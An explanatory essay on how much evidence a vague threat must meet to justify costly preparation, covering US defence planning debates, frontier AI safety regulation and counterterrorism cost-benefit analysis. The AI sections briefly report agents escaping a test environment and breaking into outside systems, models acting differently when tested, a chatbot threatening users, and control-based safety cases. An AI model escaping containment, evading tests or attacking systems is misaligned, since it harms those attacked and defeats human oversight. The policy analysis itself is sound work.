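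Five years before their attack on the uncertainty hawks, Conetta and Knight found several such assumptions in a RAND study of air power. In *Rand's New Calculus and the Impasse of US Defense Restructuring* (1993), they note that the RAND analysts assumed Iraq would invade with 4,000 tanks, when its whole army had about 2,300. The analysts also assumed that no country from outside the region would help the Americans, although Britain, France, Italy and Canada had sent 162 combat aircraft to the Gulf War. To test two wars at once, they simulated the same Gulf war twice instead of adding one in Korea. Conetta and Knight accept that such an opponent is useful for comparing weapons, but object that it does not show how large a force the country needs.

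### Working backwards from one's own weaknesses

According to Conetta and Knight, when planners can't find an enemy strong enough to worry about, they ask what it would take to defeat the United States and then imagine somebody doing it. This may reveal real weaknesses, but a weakness is not evidence that anyone can exploit it. Even the North Vietnamese, who were masters of unconventional war, depended on Soviet and Chinese support. Conetta and Knight similarly object that planners treated an advanced weapon as available to an enemy if it was on the market, although few countries could buy, maintain and use such weapons in quantity. The United States was then in effect competing with itself, because each American advance became a reason for the next.

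I think planners should still look for their own weaknesses, because an intelligent enemy will look for them too. But they also need a second step, and another chapter of *Strategic Appraisal 1997* provides one. It sets three conditions for a possible adversary: its aims conflict with American ones, it has or may acquire the military means to pursue them, and it could threaten important American interests. An adversary that meets all three gets a detailed war plan, and one that meets two deserves a hedge. Planners can usually ignore the rest in the near term. This test excludes Japan, despite its strong forces, but includes Russia and China, whose aims were uncertain.

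This filter is useful because it works without exact probabilities, but it is only as strict as the planner's reading of "may acquire". A planner who believes that any group may acquire any weapon will filter out very little.

### The price of a second war

Conetta and Knight's last objection is that the argument has no stopping point. If every possible danger counts, only complete security is enough, and no budget can buy that. They apply this to the two-war standard, and guess that the capacity for the second war costs about $50 billion a year. The United States had fought three major regional wars since 1945, so they suppose that two at once might happen only once in 60 years:

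$50 billion × 60 years = $3 trillion

A rough calculation supports the "once". The country was fighting a major war, in Korea, Vietnam or the Gulf, for about 11 or 12 of the 52 years from 1946 to 1997, or about 22% of the time. A new war began in about 6% of years. If wars start independently of one another, a second would begin during a first in about 1.3% of years, or about once every 80 years.

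The sum also ignores interest, but including it changes the result only modestly. At 3% a year, the 60 payments are worth about $1.4 trillion today. A loss 30 years away is also worth less today, so the second-war force would have to prevent a loss of about $3.4 trillion then to repay its cost.

That loss is only the extra damage from holding the second enemy back until the first war is over, instead of responding in full at once. Conetta and Knight say that $3 trillion would be worth paying if the delay meant catastrophe for the nation. They think this was true of the Cold War, but not of Korea or the Gulf. The calculation makes the price clear, but their conclusion depends on a judgement about the stakes that their opponents did not share.

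### Deterrence and the time it takes to rebuild

Troxell defended the two-war standard in September 1997, a few months before their article appeared, but his reasoning is an objection to the calculation. A force kept for a second war is useful every year if it deters attacks, so counting only the wars it fights misses most of the benefit. He argues that the United States had never faced two major wars at once because it had enough forces to deter the second. He also cites 22 occasions between 1946 and 1991 when nearly simultaneous crises required American forces.

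Deterrence is a real benefit, but no outcome could count against this version of the argument. If no second war comes, supporters can say the force deterred it, and if one does come, they can say the country needed the force. Crises are also much more common than major wars.

Later events provide weak evidence against the idea that a big military commitment in one place soon brings a major attack in another. From 2003 to 2011, the United States had large numbers of troops in both Iraq and Afghanistan. North Korea tested nuclear weapons and shelled a South Korean island in those years, but it did not invade. The evidence is weak because the United States still had troops in South Korea and most of its navy free.

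Troxell has a better argument about time. He quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who warned that a country that gave up half of its two-war force would need many years to rebuild it. Conetta and Knight, by contrast, believed that American industry was so far ahead that the country could rearm faster than a serious rival could emerge.

Ammunition production supports Troxell's argument. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American factories were making about 14,000 large artillery shells a month. The army wanted 100,000 a month by October 2025, but in the summer of 2025 it was getting about 40,000. An artillery shell is a fairly simple product and everyone could see the emergency, so it would be unwise to expect submarines or trained divisions any faster.

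The two sides were closer on the size of the second force than their language suggests. Troxell said its real purpose was to deter and defend elsewhere while the first war went on. He was willing to consider a smaller force that could halt an invasion and leave the counterattack for later. Conetta and Knight had praised a similar plan in 1993. Troxell was more cautious because he feared allies who had to wait for help would start regional arms races.

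The dispute has continued. AEI's *US Defense Policy and Strategic Guidance for a Multi-Theater Military* rejects a one-war military because such a force "presumes certainty". Hoffman's *The Next National Defense Strategy* (2025) criticises proposals to restore the two-war standard when the national debt has reached $36 trillion.

### Prior beliefs and budgets

The defence analyst Michael Fitzsimmons raised a different objection in *The Problem of Uncertainty in Strategic Planning* (2006). Leaders have to choose between options, which is hard without some view of what is more likely. If their advisers tell them that prediction is hopeless, they have only a set of worst cases and their existing beliefs to go on. Nobody has written those beliefs down or argued about them, so they go untested. Emphasising uncertainty can therefore make leaders more confident in their own instincts, when it ought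 to make them humble.

This applies to low budgets as well as high ones. A leader who has always thought a danger remote can use "nobody knows" as a reason to spend nothing.

Davis's method has the same problem. He and his colleagues want to increase the share of simulated cases in which American forces succeed, "with priority on the most important parts" of the range. Choosing those parts requires a judgement about which cases are likely or serious, and the method does not supply one. An analyst can also raise the share just by adding variations of an easy case. The simulations can still be useful, but whoever sets the priorities should write down the reasons.

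RAND's *Managing Risk in USAF Force Planning* proposes a scorecard for this purpose, to help senior Air Force leaders set out their subjective beliefs about the future and what follows from them. Fitzsimmons returned to the subject in a later monograph on how uncertainty and the Pentagon's bureaucracy undermine scenario planning. The basic question of how likely a scenario has to be before planners must prepare for it remains open in the Strategic Studies Institute's *Challenges in Using Scenario Planning for Defense Strategy*.

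In *The Uncertainty Doctrine* (2023), the political scientist Alexandra Homolar argues that the collapse of the Soviet Union did not by itself decide how much military power the United States would keep. In her account, officials, politicians and analysts won the argument against deeper cuts to the defence budget by presenting uncertainty itself as a danger, along with hostile "rogue states" such as Iraq and North Korea. People who wanted those cuts then had to show that nothing bad would happen, which is close to impossible.

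Her history fits what we know of the Base Force, whose numbers depended largely on expected budgets. An independent panel that reported to Congress in December 1997 also worried, in a passage Conetta and Knight quote, that the two-war standard had become "a means of justifying the current force structure". But the argument did not stop all cuts, since by Conetta and Knight's own figures the planned budget was 23% below the average for 1976 to 1990. Officials can also use a real danger to protect their budgets, so a history of their motives is a reason to check the claim but can't refute it.

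### The missile gap and September 11

In 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in service by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Satellite photographs then showed how few missiles there were, and by September 1961 the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers.

The United States built 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles anyway. McNamara, who was still defence secretary, explained why in a 1967 speech. The Soviet Union had the factories to build a large missile force, and although the Americans had no evidence that it planned to use them fully, he thought a planner had to prepare for the worst plausible case. He admitted that the American lead had become larger than the country needed and that the later Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to it. This is a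 strong example for Conetta and Knight's argument, because McNamara sized the force against what an enemy could do instead of what it was likely to do, and this helped to create the threat.

The intelligence estimate at least specified a weapon, a number and a date, so photographs could disprove it within three years. If the analysts had said only that the Soviet Union might some day have a dangerous number of missiles, no photograph could have disproved them.

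On September 11, 2001, 19 members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The attacks exposed weaknesses in both sides of the planning dispute. Conetta and Knight had argued that the core of the unconventional threat was cheap missiles and weapons of mass destruction in a handful of countries, but the hijackers belonged to a non-state group and used neither. The 1997 review had mentioned terrorism, but a force able to win two regional wars was no help against hijackers with small knives. The attacks also cut short the final stage of the Pentagon's next review, according to RAND's study of it.

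The threat was not especially vague either. On August 6, President George W. Bush had received an intelligence briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The commission that investigated the attacks blamed a failure of imagination, among other failures. This supports Winnefeld's plea for stranger scenarios, but only when they are used to identify specific precautions. Somebody who had asked what would happen if hijackers wanted to crash the plane could have recommended stronger cockpit doors, which are cheap. The services would probably have spent a larger allowance for uncertainty in the defence budget on more of what they were already buying.

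We can't tell from these two cases whether governments overstate threats more often than they miss them, because exaggerated threats that fade away are usually less well known than disasters nobody prepared for.

### Russia and China after 1998

One of Conetta and Knight's own forecasts, about China, was remarkably good. They wrote that in 20 years China might compare economically to the United States as Poland then did to Sweden, which could put a Soviet-style challenge within China's reach. By World Bank figures, Poland's economy in 1998 was about two-thirds the size of Sweden's, and its income per head was about 15% of Sweden's. In 2018, China's economy was about two-thirds the size of America's, and its income per head was about 16% of America's. That year the Pentagon made competition with China and Russia its main concern, and by 2020 it counted China's navy as the largest in the world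 by number of ships.

They called Russia's armed forces a ruin and thought a dozen years of dedicated investment might restore a significant part of them. Russia began a large rearmament programme after its 2008 war with Georgia, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but failed to take Kyiv. So recovery was slow and incomplete, much as they expected, and Russia did not become America's equal in conventional forces.

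They missed the harm that a weaker Russia could still do. They had listed the defence of Ukraine against Russia among the "non-standard" scenarios that RAND's analysts favoured, alongside conflict with Germany. Davis, Gompert and Kugler had put "Russia versus Ukraine" on their list of conflicts to examine, along with a "next Bosnia" in the Balkans, and within two years NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo. None of their printed examples resembles the American war in Afghanistan, but the list was still a good one and took almost no effort to write. It is less clear that the Ukraine scenario should have increased the size of the American army, because the United States sent weapons and money and kept its troops out.

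Winnefeld wrote that "the real world defies prediction", and he was largely right about individual wars. But the growth of national power over 20 years turned out to be much more predictable, and planners who treated it as equally uncertain ignored useful information. Still, a correct forecast of when a rival will emerge helps only if the country starts rearming early enough, and Conetta and Knight were too confident that it would.

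### Questions to put to a vague threat assessment

Anyone who has to approve a requirement can put these questions to the person proposing it:

- **Who or what would cause the harm, and by what steps?** Even someone who can't name the culprit may be able to describe steps that several possible culprits would have to take.
- **How likely is it, and over what period?** A wide range is an acceptable answer. "We can't rule it out" is not, because that is true of almost everything.
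- **If the claim is that one of many dangers will occur, how long is the list?** Ask for a probability for each danger, and whether they share a cause.
- **How much of the preparation would help against several of the dangers?** A proposal with little overlap needs much stronger evidence for each danger it covers.
- **Which cautious assumptions went into the figure?** Ask the analysts to relax them one at a time, and then together, and show how far the requirement falls.
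- **Does the argument start from a weakness?** If so, ask what could exploit it, and whether that person, group or system has the means.
- **What would lead the proposer to ask for less?** If a quiet decade and a disaster would both count as reasons for more, the argument doesn't depend on evidence.
- **How long would it take to build the protection after a clear warning?** Waiting makes sense if the protection is quick to build and the early harm is recoverable. If it takes ten years, the decision has to come before the evidence is complete.
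- **Did the proposer choose the amount before finding the reasons?** This doesn't make the danger false, but someone without a stake in the budget should check the figures.

People who call a danger negligible should have to answer the same questions. "There is no evidence of a threat" can be just as vague, and it means little if nobody has looked for any.

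## How much evidence a frontier AI safety requirement needs

AI policy has a dispute much like the one in defence over vague threats. If a government makes developers test each model for months, or limits how fast they may improve their models, it is certain to impose costs now to prevent harms that may never happen. Many people on both sides accept that nobody can measure the probability of the worst of these harms, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They disagree about whether such a danger can justify a costly requirement, and about who should have to prove what.

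### Published estimates of extinction risk

Many people have estimated the danger anyway. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%, according to Ajker Patrika, a Bangladeshi newspaper. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, puts it above 10% within ten years, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 there was a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030.

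In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting and known for doing it well. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive. Because 2100 is too far off to score such forecasts, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call it the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind, but they reject its results as a guide for governments.

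*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's essay for a 2022 forecasting contest, uses a chain of conditional probabilities, each with a wide range of possible values. Bates warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty is this large. If the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, the average is about 5%, which is wrong either way. Still, a government that has to act before it can find out which is true may have little to use besides the average.

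| Estimate | Who and when | Event | How they produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% median; three-quarters at 1% or less | Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Months-long tournament |
| 3% median; middle half from 0.25% to 12% | AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | The same tournament |
| About 1.6% | Bates, 2022 | Catastrophe from out-of-control AI | Model with uncertain steps |
| 5% median | 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Survey by the group AI Impacts; about 15% of those contacted replied |
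| Above 10% | Hubinger, reported in 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Personal judgement |
| 10% to 20% | Hinton, 2026 | Extinction in the coming decades | Personal judgement |
| 0% | Huang, 2026 | End of the world by 2030 | Statement in an interview |

These figures cover different events and periods, so some of them are closer than they look. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over 30 years, only about 1.3 percentage points would fall in the four years to 2030. Hinton and Huang would still disagree about those years, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

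### Three ways to produce a probability

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for forecasts of human extinction from AI.

The first way to estimate the risk is by induction from past cases, as Knight's insurer did. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these cases shows whether anyone will build an AI much more capable than humans, or lose control of it.

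A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones happen. Physicists can then calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not establish whether people could control such an AI.

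That leaves personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer about powerful AI, and few participants changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that track records can show whose judgement to trust about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, each would have to make roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

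Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of which aren't about rare events. A test made up only of rare events is far more sensitive. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens:

chance of at least one event, if 1% were right = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

That would be good evidence that the forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. But it wouldn't show how well the same person can judge the risk of extinction, so the lack of similar cases is the stronger objection.

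Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of a range. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately set aside reasons why the figures might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict people's freedom should have to justify it.

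### Measures that help in many futures

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction.

Aryeh Englander gave a good short reply in a comment on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil. He asks how, if the uncertainty is as deep as they claim, they can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. He accepts their test but would add another, that policies should also help on balance if the risk is high.

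The two tests can give very different amounts. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million a year on security that prevents $30 million of ordinary theft and fraud, which passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Another $80 million would protect only against a foreign state stealing a model that could cause a catastrophe. That extra money is wasted if the risk is negligible, but may be well worth spending if the risk is high. Their test therefore gives a government a minimum that it can defend to almost anyone. To decide whether to go further, the government has to estimate the larger risk, and calling it negligible is also an estimate. The economist Charles Jones's model of how much a country should spend, for instance, requires a probability as an input.

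Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a single figure such as 10% can't justify a large budget on its own. But an unreliable estimate doesn't show that the risk is low. A planner can treat the range in the table as a measure of disagreement and ask which requirements would be worth having across much of that range.

### Rules that produce the evidence

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He said regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and science. The same year, 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued more narrowly that policies which commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence.

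*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence before regulating can stop the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and have reasons not to collect or publish it. Unless a law requires developers to keep records, there will be few records to show that regulation is needed. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write dangers down, because a court may later see the document.

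A good record can precede a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during launch in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on food. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass a process rule sooner, because the rule will help produce the missing evidence.

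They list 15 aims, including registering frontier models, having outsiders assess them, recording how much computing power developers use, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of these, while the United Kingdom and the United States each met one, by having a government AI institute. They answer the complaint that such rules lead to stricter ones by saying this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

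The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks builds up slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits may leave people unprotected. Casper and colleagues offer a partial solution, because a duty to report incidents yields useful information whether the danger is large or small. But such process rules can also fail. If models behave differently when they detect a test, a law could require years of testing that produces falsely reassuring results.

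The distinction between process and substance also helps less than it seems to in deciding how large a requirement should be. A rule that every model must go through three weeks of outside testing is a process rule, and so is one that demands a year, but the second could burden a developer as much as a temporary ban. Casper and colleagues have a strong case for registration, where the main downside is some unnecessary paperwork. Their argument gets weaker as the required staff, money and delay increase, so each extra month of testing needs its own justification.

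Others think collecting evidence first would be too slow. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has supported transparency laws as a first step towards stricter ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that this is hard to square with his own forecast of very powerful AI within one or two years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. At that pace, stricter rules would arrive after the systems they were meant for. A legislature could save time by putting the stricter requirement in the first law and stating which findings would bring it into force.

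### The burden of proof on developers

A stricter approach would require developers to prove safety before going ahead. Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that frontier developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as firms do in other dangerous industries. Akash Wasil and colleagues called a similar proposal "affirmative safety" the same year. Their reasoning applies Narayanan and Kapoor's point about freedom to developers, since releasing a dangerous model also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them.

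The developer would make its argument in a safety case, a structured document that sets out why a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and gives the evidence for each step. Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe four kinds of argument that it could use:

- **Inability.** The model can't cause the harm, even when skilled testers try to make it do so.
- **Control.** The model might be able to cause the harm, but monitoring, restricted access and other barriers would stop it.
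- **Trustworthiness.** The model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference.** AI advisers that have themselves earned trust judge the system to be safe.

All four work best on dangers that someone has described. Testers can show that a model fails at a particular laboratory task, but they can't run a test for "anything harmful". A very weak model is an exception because it can't do much of anything, but this argument weakens as models become more capable.

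Control works better than the others against dangers nobody has described. If every action a model takes must pass through a monitored connection, the developer can block some harms it did not foresee. The developer must then show in its safety case that the model has no other way out. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment meant to contain them, which suggests this is hard to show.

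A developer can't prove that no undescribed danger exists, because it can rule out only the dangers on its list and can't test whether the list is complete. Current lists aren't even thorough. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A literal duty to prove that nothing can go wrong would therefore forbid every capable model, however careful its developer.

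Drug regulators put the burden of proof on the producer without asking for the impossible. A company must show in trials that a medicine is safe enough for its purpose, and doctors report side effects after it goes on sale. The painkiller Vioxx passed its trials in the 1990s, but Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The system allowed a correction, though only after patients had been harmed. Hinton worries that an AI takeover would allow none, saying "you don’t get a second chance" in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*.

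A workable burden of proof has to consist of specific claims. A regulator could require evidence that the model fails certain dangerous tasks, that staff can detect and stop an escaping agent within a stated time, and that the controls keep working when one of them breaks. It would also have to decide how much evidence is enough for each claim. Some risk would remain from dangers that nobody has described, and the regulator should say openly that it accepts this risk.

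Who bears the burden of proof matters most when neither side can prove its case, because the side with the burden then loses. Narayanan and Kapoor would let development continue in that situation, while a strict safety-case regime would stop it. The choice between them depends on whether wrongly continuing or wrongly stopping would be worse, and on whether anyone could undo the mistake.

### Evidence, motive and the public dispute of autumn 2026

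These arguments reached a much larger audience in September 2026. After Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill humanity, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, its proposals began with giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to AI companies. The harder steps included common limits among companies, international testing and a "speed limit" on models that can build improved versions of themselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace should be slower than it could be. He acknowledged that safety cases and monitoring have significant costs but thought they were well worth it.

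Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’* quotes posts in which President Donald Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the word referred to the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years. But even Hubinger's figure leaves a large chance that nothing of the kind happens, so denying that extinction is certain doesn't answer Hubinger.

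Huang's better argument, which he made to the podcaster Ezra Klein, is that a prediction isn't scientific just because a scientist makes it, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). This applies to Hinton's 10%, which rests on his own judgement, and equally to Huang's 0%, which is a bolder claim because no record or theory supports complete certainty. Hinton replied that nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed. He uses a number only to convey that the danger is serious, and compares it to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. The comparison is a reason to consider a 10% risk too high, but not to think the risk is 10%.

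In *Fool's Expertise*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) notes that in 2016 Hinton wanted hospitals to stop training radiologists because he expected machines to replace them soon. Cantrill attributes the mistake to ignorance of what radiologists do besides reading images, and thinks Hinton is again speaking outside his field. This is a fair reason to discount Hinton's authority. But nobody has shown expertise in predicting human extinction, so those who call the danger absurd have no authority on the question either.

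Huang and Cantrill also think existing law, such as product liability, already holds developers responsible for harm. This objection to extra rules doesn't depend on anyone's probability estimate, and it is a serious one for ordinary damage, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take care. That incentive weakens when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and nobody could enforce liability after an extinction.

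Much of the quarrel was about motives instead:

- Huang said that the leaders spreading doomsday stories "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", as Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) he linked the talk about cybersecurity to products that the industry was about to launch.
- Some critics thought Amodei and Altman were courting investors before selling shares to the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.
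- Hinton suggested that Nvidia profits from rapid development. Eastern Eye's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says there is a zero per cent chance* puts the company's value at about $5.3 trillion.
- Casper and colleagues had used the same tactic in 2025. They compared calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying campaigns, and found that five of the 17 researchers in Bommasani's group had not disclosed industry ties.

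As with the Pentagon's budgets, all these suspicions could be correct without changing the probability of a catastrophe. Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for the evidence. If only Anthropic can see what its models did in a test, its interests are a good reason to want outsiders to look, whether the company is exaggerating the danger or hiding it. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future distrusted the "self-interested billionaires" but still thought people should take their warnings seriously.

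The charge that regulation protects the leading companies is partly a claim about its effects, which people can check. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would agree on the standards and the speed limits, with a waiver from competition law. Suppose a rule costs every developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $100 million would spend half. The rule could be necessary and still damage competition. A government can reduce the damage by making the cost depend on how dangerous a model is and by keeping the companies from writing the rules.

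At the end of September, Trump responded with a 308-word voluntary accord, which six companies signed. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said it lacked even the specific testing guidelines in the earlier voluntary commitments under President Biden. An agreement that sets no amounts avoids the problem of how much evidence a requirement needs only because it requires very little.

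### What the 2026 incidents add

Some of the dangers in this dispute stopped being hypothetical in 2026, when evidence emerged of AI agents exceeding their instructions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and Eastern Eye reported that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies before stopping.

Nobody has observed an AI system keep control of important infrastructure against determined human resistance, let alone cause deaths on a large scale. The incidents so far do not give a failure rate. An agent that breaks into a computer while pursuing an assigned task may have no wider aim, but it could still do a great deal of damage.

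People with different starting beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same incident. Suppose one official puts the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 10%. Both think such a break-in is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, the first should move to about 3% and the second to 25%. Both have good reason to worry more, but their estimates remain about as far apart in relative terms. The factor of three is also a judgement.

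indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'* quotes a more specific forecast from Amodei's essay, that within six months to a year an AI "swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Unlike a probability of extinction by 2100, this has a deadline close enough to be useful. Evaluators could agree now on which abilities such a swarm would need and test for them in early and late 2027. If the abilities don't appear, people should trust his later warnings less.

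The incidents already justify paying to isolate test environments better, monitor agents and report escapes quickly, because these measures would be worth having even if nothing worse ever happened. A general limit on the speed of development costs far more, so justifying it requires evidence that the failures become more dangerous as models improve and that developers can't fix them fast enough at the current pace.

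## Choosing an amount when probabilities are missing

The incidents of 2026 may justify better isolation of test environments, but a developer still has to decide whether to spend $10 million or $100 million on it. The developer can't calculate expected loss without knowing the probability of harm. Other methods need less information. Planners can work out how likely the harm would have to be for the spending to be worthwhile, compare budgets by their worst results, simulate thousands of futures, or spend a little now and more if warning signs appear.

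### The break-even probability

The break-even probability is the lowest probability of harm at which a safety measure repays its cost. Suppose a measure costs C a year, the harm would cause a loss of L, and the measure removes a fraction r of the risk. If the yearly probability of the harm is p, the measure saves p × r × L a year on average. It breaks even when that saving equals C:

p* = C / (rL)

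If $100 million a year removes 10% of the risk of a $100 billion loss, the break-even probability p* is $100 million divided by $10 billion, or 1% a year. People who disagree about the probability then only have to decide whether it is above or below 1%.

Suppose one staff member puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion failure at 1 in 100, another puts it at 1 in 10,000, and a measure would remove 10% of the risk. Both would pay up to $100,000 a year for the measure, and neither would pay more than $10 million, but they would disagree about any price in between.

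A planner can use the formula only to test a proposed amount. To find the right amount, the planner has to apply it to each addition separately, because the most effective precautions usually come first. Suppose the first $100 million removes 10% of the risk of a $100 billion loss, a second removes another 3%, and a third another 1%. Their break-even probabilities are 1%, 3.3% and 10%. Together, the three break even at 2.1%, so someone who believed the chance of the loss was 2.5% would approve the whole package, even though the last $200 million would not repay its cost.

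The formula is as sensitive to r as to p, and r is often no better known. If the first $100 million removes 1% of the risk instead of 10%, its break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%. A planner has no good way to estimate r for a danger that nobody has described.

Very large losses cause a different problem, because almost any precaution that works will pass the break-even test. If the harm is human extinction, and the planner values each of 8 billion lives at $7 million, L is $56,000 trillion. A measure that costs $100 million and removes 10% of the risk then breaks even if the annual probability of extinction is about 1 in 56 million. The dispute therefore moves from how likely the disaster is to whether the precaution works.

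### American homeland security after 2001

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, applied the formula to American spending against terrorism. John Mueller is a political scientist and Mark Stewart a civil engineer. By their count, the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security by 2009 than before the attacks of September 2001. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had removed 50% of the risk and that the new money had removed another 45%, which they considered generous. They then calculated how often attacks would have to succeed, without the new money, for it to pay:

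| Type of attack | Loss from one attack | Attacks a year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Car bomb in Times Square | $100 million | 1,667 |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 0.83 (one every 14 months) |
| Nuclear explosion in Manhattan | $5 trillion | 0.033 (one every 30 years) |

They concluded that the increase had been excessive. The first figure is uncertain because it depends on the assumed cost of a small attack. In a later article, *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) put the cost of a Times Square bomb at about $500 million, similar to that of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which closed businesses and kept visitors away. That change alone would reduce the figure from 1,667 attacks a year to 333, which is still nearly one a day.

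Mueller and Stewart doubt that the spending explains why there were few attacks, because there were also few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were in place. By their figures, Islamist terrorists carried out one bombing of Boston's size in the United States in the following 12 years. If all the defences together stopped 95% of such attacks, there would have been about 20 without them, or fewer than two a year. The 2014 article, which credits the new spending with removing 50% of the risk, puts the break-even point at 300 a year. For the spending to pay for itself by preventing attacks of this size, the defences would have to have stopped more than 99.9% of them.

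The reply is much stronger for rare disasters. Even if terrorists had a 3.3% chance each year of exploding a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, there would be a two-thirds chance of 12 years without an explosion. So the absence of an explosion can't show that the risk was below the break-even level. Mueller and Stewart respond that anyone who fears this attack should pay for measures against nuclear terrorism instead of spending tens of billions on general protection.

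They also mention Dick Cheney, then vice president, who said in 2001 that a 1% chance of al-Qaeda having a nuclear weapon should be treated as a certainty. Having a weapon is only the first step towards exploding it in Manhattan, but even a 1% yearly chance of a $5 trillion loss would, by their formula, justify $22.5 billion a year, less than a third of the increase. Treating that 1% as 100% would justify a hundred times as much.

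Judging the $75 billion as a whole also obscures large differences between its parts. The FBI was spending about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If that spending removed 90% of the risk, preventing one attack like September 11 every 60 years would cover the cost. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much, but Mueller and Stewart think they reduced the risk very little.

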